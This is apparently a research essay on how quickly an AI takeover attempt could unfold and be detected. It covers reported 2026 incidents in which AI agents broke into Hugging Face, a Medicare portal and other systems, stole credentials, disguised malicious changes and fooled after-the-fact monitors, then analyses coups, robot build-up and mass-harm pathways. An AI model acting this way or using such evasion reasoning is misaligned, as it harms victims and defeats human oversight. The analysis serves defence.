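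But the agents made little effort to hide from people, which made them easier to catch. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmless-sounding labels to malicious changes in Hugging Face's files. The agents did often reason about getting past automatic security checks, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained disguised actions, all in small trials.

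A careful attacker would have to work more slowly to stay hidden. If it took ten times as long, the roughly three days between choosing Hugging Face and administering its clusters would become about 29. That is still well short of the 54 days that passed at OpenAI between the first sign and the decisive alert, so a patient attacker could still finish before a defence this slow responded. The factor of ten is invented, and staying hidden might slow an attacker down much more than that.

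The reduced safeguards matter more for how often such an attack would happen than for how fast it would be. In OpenAI's later tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. If that result holds up, it is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but an agent that did attack could still be just as fast. A criminal or a hostile state running its own model would also have no reason to add the safeguards.

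### How much outsiders could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, and OpenAI supplied more data when the first sets proved incomplete. They estimate that the agents in these records produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But most of the records have small gaps, so they contain only a little over 90% of that activity. There was so much material that they relied on AI agents to read much of it, and those agents made mistakes. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

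OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove information that was not public. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July and left out the effectiveness of safeguards, the break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's response. The sequence of events inside Hugging Face is based on records from two companies and a partly independent review, but the whole timeline for 19 July, including the 956 secrets, comes from OpenAI alone, which has an interest in how that day looks. Still, much of what OpenAI published is embarrassing, so the report is unlikely to have been written only to reassure.

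### A simulated network with nobody defending it

Unlike a real attack, a simulated one can be repeated under controlled conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs agents against a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the institute's spring 2026 tests, some models completed all 32 steps in some of their runs.

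Such a simulation, called a range, can show that a single agent can link a long series of break-ins without help. The Hugging Face attack can't show this, because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries. A range also lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. But this one has no active defenders to read the alerts, change passwords or disconnect a machine that is behaving oddly, so an agent can set off any number of alerts and keep retrying a step until something works.

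Even mediocre defenders could greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a 32-step attack. If an agent could otherwise complete every step, but defenders had a 3% chance of catching and removing it at each one, it would get through the whole network about 38% of the time (0.97³²). Its chance would be lower if each step took several attempts that defenders could notice. The 3% is made up, and real chances vary from step to step, but an agent that gets a high score on an undefended range could still fail often against a company that is watching for intruders.

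The agents coped poorly when Hugging Face finally cancelled their credentials on 13 July. One agent warned the others that a stolen key no longer worked. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

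## How long intrusions and unauthorised AI actions go unnoticed

Hugging Face took about two days to notice the agents on its servers. Most of the other AI incidents that became known in 2026 went unnoticed for months, although the models' developers have described little or no effort by the models to hide.

News reports tend to give a single figure for the delay after an intrusion or unauthorised AI action, but that figure can refer to any of four intervals: from the action to its detection, from detection to attribution, from a developer tracing the action to its own model to telling the victim, or from the action to public disclosure. The last usually includes the other three, plus the time people spend deciding what to publish.

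| Incident | Action to detection | Detection to attribution | Attribution to telling the victim | Action to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | Up to 54 days | 0 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip, July | 72 days | 0 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | About 3 months for the earliest | 0 days | 3 days | 3–4 months for the earliest |
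| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | 6–8 months | 0 days | | 7–8 months |
| Gemini breaks into three companies, May | | | | About 4 months |

The Gemini row is the least certain. It comes from a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, not from Google. The article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, gives only the time Google took to confirm the breaches.

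The attribution column has zeros because OpenAI and Anthropic found these actions in records of their own models' work, so they learned what had happened and which model had done it at the same time. Victims have a harder time working out who was responsible. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic didn't discover its model's part in the attack until it searched its own records in July.

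### How the delays arose

Information Age reconstructed the Australian case in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, using documents that a minister released to parliament. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The delay is usually given as 84 days because that count starts from the date in the United States, where it was still 18 June.

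The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at it for 35 and a half hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it for at least 88 days. The public found out on 24 September, Australian time, when SBS News reported the prime minister's announcement in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

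Even then, OpenAI's account of the agent's actions was changing. In its first email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In its later public statement, which IT-Online summarised in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A defender who relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use.

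On 18 July, during a test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through the Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so nobody in the department had a reason to look for it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reported that the police then found it in the website's records. The case shows that an unwanted action can stay in two organisations' records for ten weeks without either of them noticing, but a form submitted during a test is a poor guide to how long a break-in would last.

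Anthropic's earlier break-ins were more serious. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) put this detail in its headline. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day, so nearly all of the three months had passed before anyone searched.

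OpenAI's review, which found the Australian breach, also began because of the July Hugging Face attack. The delays in the table therefore depend heavily on when each action took place relative to that attack. The January break-in has the longest delay mainly because it came first, although Anthropic's initial search also missed it. Without the July attack, some of these incidents might still be unknown. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

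### Why a median of 70 days is not a detection time

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, keeps a public list of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the list had 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, and the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

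A 70-day delay in disclosure could be mostly time before the company detected the incident or mostly time between detection and publication. The two cases in the table with full dates fall in between. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 83 days passed before detection, another 9 before Anthropic told the police, and another 2 before it told the public. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before detection and at least 43 after it. Manifold found that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of its incidents, so outsiders often can't separate the two periods.

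The median also depends on when Manifold counted. The count stopped on 30 October, so an incident from September could be on the list only if its developer disclosed it within 59 days. Missing the slower disclosures of recent incidents makes the median too low. The reviews that followed the Hugging Face attack push the median up, because they brought out a backlog of old incidents all at once. Developers that check their agents every day should have shorter delays.

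For rivals, though, 70 days may be a better estimate of the delay than the developer's own detection time. A competing company or foreign government with no source inside the developer generally learns of an incident when the developer or the victim discloses it. If rivals had to wait 70 days, an attempt with 30 exposed days, as in the earlier worked example, would be over long before they began deciding how to respond. They could find out sooner by monitoring for themselves or by persuading developers to warn them privately. The wait could be much longer if the developer's leaders were behind the attempt, because they would not want to disclose it.

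### How long human intruders last

Defenders have had far more practice with human intruders than with unauthorised AI actions. Each year Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes the median dwell time in its cases, which is the number of days an intruder was present before being detected. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

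Intrusions have come to be detected much sooner, partly because monitoring has improved and partly because intruders' aims have changed. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom have to reveal themselves. In Mandiant's cases from 2024, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 5 days when the attacker revealed it, 10 days when the victim found it and 26 days when an outsider told the victim. An AI system trying to take power would not announce itself, so the 10-day and 26-day medians are more relevant.

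An intruder can do a lot in two weeks. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. So a typical intruder has probably spread well before anyone notices, though the comparison is rough because the two firms study different sets of attacks.

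Mandiant and CrowdStrike both sell security, so they benefit when customers fear fast attackers. Their samples are also unusual, because Mandiant mostly sees break-ins serious enough for the victim to hire investigators, while CrowdStrike sees networks that already run its software. Sophos (2026), another security vendor, argues that AI has changed the speed of intrusions more than their nature, since attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out through channels that defenders can observe.

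States carried out the best-known intrusions that stayed hidden for a long time. By September 2019, hackers had entered the systems of SolarWinds, an American company whose software other organisations use to manage their networks. From March 2020 they hid their code in the software's updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, uncovered the attack in December 2020 after becoming a victim itself, about 15 months after the hackers first got into SolarWinds. The US government did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021.

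In February 2024, American agencies and their allies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group mostly used legitimate accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, so there was little unfamiliar software to find. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. An AI system would do something similar in the hidden phase of a takeover attempt, but it would also have to keep its other preparations secret.

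### The intrusions that nobody has found

All these figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. Suppose defenders find 60 of 100 break-ins, after a median of 14 days, and never find the other 40. The published median is 14 days, but the true median is the time it takes to find 50 of the 100, or five-sixths of the break-ins defenders will ever find. If 400 break-ins stay hidden instead of 40, the published median is still 14 days, even though most intrusions last as long as the intruder likes.

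Skilled people hid for 15 months in the SolarWinds intrusion and for five years in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but neither case shows how long the most skilled people can hide.

Lists of AI incidents also give different totals. METR examined the agents' messages after the Hugging Face attack. It had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, using confidential information from four developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Manifold lists 59, and the Mitiga co-founder counts more than 80. They use different definitions and sources, so the differences between their totals don't show how many cases remain hidden.

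Anthropic's two searches for break-ins could both have missed the same cases, because both relied on AI to look for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first search found three break-ins, and a much broader one found four, including the original three. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a second. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the overlap. Applied to Anthropic's searches, this formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean no break-ins remain undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. A break-in that left no sign of internet access would escape both searches without changing the estimate.

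Defenders can get better evidence by staging intrusions and counting how many their monitors catch, though this only measures how well they detect methods they already know about.

### What determines how quickly somebody notices

Investigators can't find an intrusion without a record of it, and the Mitiga co-founder says that companies typically keep security logs for 90 days. Services Australia received its warning on day 83, so an agency with a typical policy would have had about a week before it started losing the relevant entries. Google reportedly took four months over the Gemini breaches, by which time the entries would be gone under the same policy. The co-founder also advises victims to rely on logs from their own systems, kept where an agent can't reach them, because an agent's account of its own behaviour is unverified.

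Monitoring can also miss an incident if it doesn't cover the runs where the incident happened. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs that it thought could have had internet access. This review missed the set of runs containing the January break-in, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe as the first four.

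A search on that scale produces many false leads. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the four known break-ins account for seven test runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged. If a person could check a transcript in ten minutes, reading all the flagged transcripts would take roughly 770 working years. Anthropic used Claude to read them instead, which few organisations could do. Legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, as *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* in The Next Web points out, so a developer that doesn't search has no duty to report the incidents it misses.

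Some actions are hard to classify as unauthorised even after someone has read the record. OpenAI's Australian review found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health agency's reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible. To the agency, such a query could look like an ordinary request for statistics.

Developers are much better placed than victims to detect an intrusion by an AI agent, because they can see the agent's reasoning, where a plan to break in may be spelled out, while the victim sees only a login with a valid password. Developers have this advantage only while the agent runs on computers they control. Copies in a rogue deployment outside the company would leave no transcripts for the developer to search, so detection would fall to the victims, who did badly in the cases above.

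Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to conceal what they were doing. Each incident also involved a single copy working alone, and these are about the easiest conditions for detection. Yet in testing, Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI attack. The model had repeatedly stated that it was inside a simulation, and the monitors accepted this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. They might have cut the detection delay from months to minutes, though Anthropic was testing them on incidents it already understood.

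An intruder that wants to hide can prepare ways to evade monitoring. Sophos describes a criminal operation whose AI agents produced more than 70 techniques for evading security software, recording each result and improving on it in the next round. The agents did in days what had taken people weeks. The SolarWinds hackers avoided detection mostly by limiting their activity. Their code lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, and they exploited only a small fraction of the organisations that had installed it. An AI system could be just as patient while gaining access, but it would become easier to detect once it began using that access against people who could see the effects.

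## How long it takes to gain physical force

An attacker with administrator rights to a company's servers can still lose control if somebody cuts the power. To stay in control, it eventually needs physical force or a threat serious enough to deter everyone from resisting.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists eight pathways to such an advantage, any of which might be enough, and proposes assessing each one's material needs and breakout time. An attacker using a drone swarm or nanotechnology would have to build it first. Industrial capture, the manipulation of people and cyberweapons exploit what others have already built, while disarming a nuclear power might require both building and exploiting. Chemical and biological weapons need a laboratory but no industry. The eighth pathway covers any method nobody has thought of yet.

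Pimpale poses these questions in the first part of a series but doesn't estimate any breakout times there. Robot production, military coups and pandemics suggest some rough answers.

### Building robots and factories

If robots can build more robots, the time needed to raise a large force depends on how quickly the robot workforce doubles. Ten doublings multiply the workforce by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten years if it doubles every year, two and a half years if it doubles every three months, and ten months if it doubles every month.

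Today's factories are far from the faster rates. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the ten-month doubling time for four-legged robots, which customers already buy for inspection and security.

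They also examined how production responds to a sudden surge in demand. American fighter plane output was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War surge and by 180% a year after it. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar push might cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to between five and eight months.

These estimates assume that people run the factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. At present people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. A fully automated economy could put far more of its output into new machines. Binder calculates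 that such an economy would double in size about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, 2022–2025 trend | 33 months | 27½ years |
| Fully automated economy, with construction delays | Under 2 years | Under 20 years |
| Fully automated economy, without delays | About 1 year | About 10 years |
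| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 trend | 10 months | About 8 years |
| Four-legged robots after a surge in demand | 5–8 months | 4–7 years |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 trend | 6 months | 5 years |

Binder's rate applies to an economy that is already automated, and automating it would take time. He expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. The number of robots would grow much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work showed that such growth is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculation assumes that AI can do all the work people do.

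The first new factories would also take months or years to open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Production would also be limited by the supply of reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid robot needs dozens of them, and the world currently makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

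Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even 10 million would be only about 600 times the output of 2025. They leave out robots that build robots and AI that manages the expansion. Either could speed up growth in production, though mostly after the first wave of factories.

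Besides robots, an AI system would need chips to run more copies of itself. Existing chips can be installed quickly. Elon Musk's xAI said it got the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, using an old factory building. Making new chips is much slower. TSMC, a chipmaker, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production only at the end of 2024.

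### How much faster it could go

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year, which is similar to Binder's starting estimate. They think much smaller machines might eventually do so in days or weeks, partly because living things can. One reader objected to treating biology as a speed limit, arguing that a cheetah's top speed doesn't limit how fast a robot can run. Another passed on the concern that the paper underestimates how much more people could produce under AI direction, if the best workers are many times better than the average.

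Both objections are reasons to expect faster growth. But they mostly concern how far technology and management could eventually improve, and an attacker would have to start with existing factories. Doubling every month is hard to imagine while even exceptionally fast construction of a car plant takes eight months.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra distinguishes a fast view from a slow one. On the fast view, AI first improves itself through software alone, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence then makes centuries of technical progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve that far until machines have automated the whole chain of production behind it, including the physical work. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but people see physical signs of the change before AI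 can do all of a scientist's job. Current figures for factories and parts fit the slow view better, but they don't rule out the fast one, which depends on technology that wouldn't need those factories.

### What outsiders could see from a distance

A growing force gives opponents more time if they notice it while it is small. If it grows steadily and becomes unstoppable at a certain size, then

*exposed time = doubling time × number of doublings left when others can first notice it.*

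Suppose satellites or trade records would reveal an AI's physical force at one sixty-fourth of the size it needs for a takeover. The force must then double six more times, which gives opponents six years to stop it if it doubles yearly and six months if it doubles monthly. If they can't detect it until it reaches a quarter of the size it needs, only two doublings remain, and they have two years or two months.

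A large robot-building programme would be very hard to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres) of factory floor, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Satellites would show the factories being built. Construction would take about 40,000 people, and at least as many would work in the finished plants. The robots would need around 20 times the world's present output of one common type of reducer, a gearbox used in robot joints, so suppliers would know long before the factories were finished. Data centres are also hard to hide, because one with 100,000 AI chips can need as much electricity as a small city.

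A small force would be easier to build. At the same density, a factory of about 10,000 square metres, the size of an ordinary warehouse, could make 10,000 humanoids in a year. Making them would take about 2% of the world's yearly output of the scarcest reducers, and an attacker could spread the orders among several front companies. Drones are even easier to build. The world makes 10,000 of them in under six hours, and Ukraine's drone industry began in small workshops. Drones come closer to Pimpale's idea of a covert capability than any other weapon an attacker could build.

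Even the large programme might not alarm anyone, because honest companies would be building the same things. Binder expects a great deal of capital to go into robotics once AI can do human work. At first the prices of machinery and other physical goods would rise, as investors outbid other buyers for what they need to make robots. Economists tracking prices and analysts counting factories in satellite images would see a boom, but they couldn't tell from it whose orders the robots would follow.

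A slow build-up also leaves time for other states to fall behind permanently. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two rival blocs whose gains from AI pay for more computing power and better AI. In 40% to 60% of 4,000 runs with different assumptions, depending on the set-up, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. His summary of the same name gives the median time to reach that point as about 10 years where AI sped up its own improvement, though a few runs took only three, and 14.5 years where the lead grew through investment alone.

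The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. He also models income but not military power, and a country could probably overpower a rival long before it was 100 times as rich. But his results give some idea of how quickly delay becomes dangerous. If the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to slow the leader's research and restrict its growth, it avoided permanent defeat in over 90% of the investment-driven cases, but in only 12% of the cases where AI was improving itself.

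### Taking over an army that already exists

An attacker could avoid nearly all of this construction by taking control of a state's existing forces. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group of people do this. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that had taken over their jobs might not refuse.

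"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state or company leader could make AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the institution he runs. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at things like hacking and military planning. The paper focuses on people who direct AI, but an AI system acting on its own could exploit the same obedient forces if it got control of them.

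Coups are quick even without AI. Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968) describes them as using guns to help persuade people, and as rarely succeeding if the guns are used much. *How to Seize a Country*, a Time article on the book, gives their average length as about 13 hours from the physical launch. The plotters are most vulnerable during those hours, when they have come into the open but do not yet control the state. Coups can fail just as quickly. In August 1972, fighter jets tried and failed to shoot down the plane carrying Morocco's king, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, who was dead by the end of the day.

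A very small part of an army can carry out a coup. Time mentions that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 (5%) overthrew the government of Ghana, and that 3,500 from an army of 600,000 (about 0.6%) brought Park Chung Hee to power in South Korea. Neither group could have defeated the rest of its army, so the rest must have chosen not to fight.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 in *Seizing Power*. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that Singh interviewed officers caught up in coups in Ghana, and most told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side they thought would win, partly to protect their own soldiers. According to a review in *Australian Outlook*, Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that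 most of the army has already joined the coup. If enough officers believe it, it becomes true. The point of no return in a coup may therefore come when the undecided officers make up their minds, which can be before the plotters control much.

Governments can win in the same way. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they called off an attack on parliament at the last moment. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of the city centre, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising. Ending it still took three days, because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

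Orbach thinks the Japanese case also reveals a gap in Singh's theory. Officers abandoned the rebels because they regarded the emperor's word as sacred, so beliefs about who deserves to rule can decide who people expect to win. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely were in Ghana, where such beliefs may have mattered less. Singh's account of why small forces succeed is still convincing, but it doesn't imply that a few hundred robots could take any capital. They would need most of the people with guns to believe resistance was hopeless.

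AI could help an attacker create that belief by sending every officer a forged message from a colleague who had supposedly changed sides, and answering their questions in the colleague's voice. The plotters Singh studied had to rely mainly on a broadcast, which no longer works so well. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Forged messages might overcome this problem by reaching every phone at once. But officers who know that voices can be faked may stop believing any message, and it's unclear which side that would help.

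### Why automated forces would make a coup faster

Automated weapons could remove the need to persuade most of the army, because a machine with a secret loyalty doesn't wait to see which side is winning. If such machines made up most of a country's forces, the time during which the plotters are exposed could fall from 13 hours to the time the machines need to reach their targets. Robots that already guarded the ministries and barracks could seize them in minutes. Police, civil servants and the public would still have to decide whether to obey the new rulers, but only after the plotters had won the fight.

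The preparations would also be harder to detect. Luttwak points out that before a sudden coup, plotters must agree on who will do what and who will get which job afterwards. Rulers' spies listen mainly for those conversations, and Syria's government had five competing agencies doing this even before the civil war. A chief executive whose company supplies an army's AI would need to talk to far fewer people, perhaps only the handful of engineers who could hide an instruction in the system, and an AI system acting on its own might not need anyone's help.

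But before anyone can misuse these machines, an army has to fund, test and buy them, and trust them with tasks that soldiers now do. If armed forces are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, this could take decades, and even a hurried programme would probably take years. Most of this process would be visible, at least to the government buying the machines.

If a test could find the robots' hidden loyalty, exposed time starts with the first delivery, and a careful government has years to stop the coup. If no test could find it, the first noticeable sign may be the robots moving into position. Buying the robots would then be a warning that a coup is possible, but not that somebody has planned one.

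Governments can also use the time to make sure that no single system controls all the weapons. Luttwak considers separate and competing forces by far the most important protection against a coup. His example is South Korea, which merged the security services of its army, navy and air force in 1977, at American urging, to respond better to North Korean commandos. Two years later the president was assassinated, and the general in charge of the merged service used it to take power. Luttwak believes the general could not have done so against three rival services.

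An army that bought all its AI from one supplier would repeat the merger on a larger scale. Using several suppliers would help only if their systems didn't share a weakness, and it would make coordination harder. Luttwak blames much of the poor performance of Arab armies on rulers who kept their forces from cooperating. A government in a tense rivalry with another country might decide, as South Korea did, that coordination matters more.

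### Mass harm without an industry

Some attacks, such as releasing a new disease, need neither a factory nor an army. Covid-19 gives a rough idea of how long the world takes to respond to a new disease. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, some weeks after the first known patients fell ill. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial on 2 December, 326 days later, and most of the world waited much longer for doses.

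Governments could act sooner with measures such as isolating patients and closing borders, which did not require knowing where the virus came from. Attribution was by far the slowest step, since scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin. Vaccine developers could probably go faster next time, but testing and manufacturing would still take months. A deliberate attack might therefore do much of its damage before medicines arrived, and its victims might never be sure who was responsible.

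Making a country's people ill doesn't give an attacker control of it. An AI system that still depended on human industry would also soon stop running if it killed everyone who operates the power stations and chip plants. Cotra's example of how AI could drive humanity extinct therefore requires both a "superplague" and self-copying computers that let the AI systems "survive without us".

Binder's figures suggest that this condition is demanding. He argues that a few jobs that only people can do would hardly slow an automated economy at first. If people had to handle one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into those jobs. But if the people were gone, nobody would do that twentieth task, production that relied on it would halt, and the economy might collapse. For an AI system that wants to outlast humanity, the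 breakout time therefore has to include nearly all the time it takes to automate industry, even if the attack itself takes days. The exception would be if new technology replaced industry altogether.

An AI that needs human workers might still kill some people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable causes a disease but leaves most people alive, so it has human workers until robots can replace them. Such a plan is slower than killing everyone, and it works only as long as people don't realise who caused the disease.

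It also doesn't protect anyone from an attacker that doesn't care what happens afterwards. Pimpale imagines a biological weapon that spares only a few people who are immune, and says a terrorist group might accept this outcome but a democracy never would. An AI system with a goal it could complete quickly might not care about surviving either. These attackers could do irreversible harm without ever governing.

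An attacker who does want to govern might prefer to threaten. A threat leaves the power stations and their staff intact, and it can take effect as soon as the attacker makes it. But opponents then learn that they have an enemy and roughly what it can do. They may obey while they look for a defence, so the attacker has to stay ahead of them for as long as it wants to be obeyed. The people who keep an AI system running also have some reason to doubt that it would carry out a threat against them, though this doubt would fade as robots took over their work.

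### Which pathway an attacker would try first

Pimpale offers two rules for guessing which pathway matters most. He expects early superintelligent systems to develop technologies that people already foresee before stranger ones, because the foreseen ones should be easier. He also expects an attacker with rivals to take the first pathway it thinks will work, since waiting gives the rivals time to catch up.

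He supports the first rule by recalling that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. One famous success doesn't show how many predicted weapons never appeared, or how many real ones surprised everybody. Wells also knew roughly what was coming but not when, and the date matters most for a breakout time. The second rule has better support, because the calculation about waiting for better odds leads to the same conclusion when rivals are close behind.

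Together, the rules make seizing an existing army a more likely first step than building a robot industry from nothing. Someone who took over an automated army could control a country within a day, leaving its citizens a few hours to stop the takeover. The new rulers could then build factories in the open with the government's authority. Foreign governments would have much longer, perhaps several years, before the new industry outgrew their own. But Binder estimates that if they started automating two years after the new rulers did, their opponent would have four times their production.

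## From knowing to stopping: companies and states

A security analyst who spots an intruder may be unable to stop them. In an example from FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an analyst notices someone using stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The official responsible for the affected service wants to know what will break, and a federal agency gets a warning without the evidence it would need to act. The FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning its partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Faster warnings will help only if someone who receives them has the authority to act.

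### Who can stop an AI company's agents

An engineer on call can usually end a single test quickly, but stopping every run of a company's best model is a much bigger decision. If the runs use 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each (an invented price), a pause wastes $4.8 million a day and lets competitors catch up. An engineer with an ambiguous alert will therefore want a manager's approval, and the manager may want an executive's. If it takes 50 minutes to reach and brief each of three people, the decision takes two and a half hours. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took about that long to read 956 stored secrets.

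A company could settle the question in advance. Pausing is worthwhile if

*probability that the alert is real × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause.*

If a pause costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the problem is real, a company should pause whenever it thinks the chance of a real problem is above 0.5%. But near that threshold, about 199 of every 200 pauses would be false alarms, and staff who had sat through dozens of them might start looking for reasons to carry on.

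The company also has to work out what to stop. Other copies of the misbehaving agent may do the same thing, and so may other models with similar training. The agent may also have stolen passwords or left behind code that restarts it. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a US government workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports participants' concern that cutting off one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services. Defenders may have to cancel the agent's permissions everywhere. Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

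### What the US government advises

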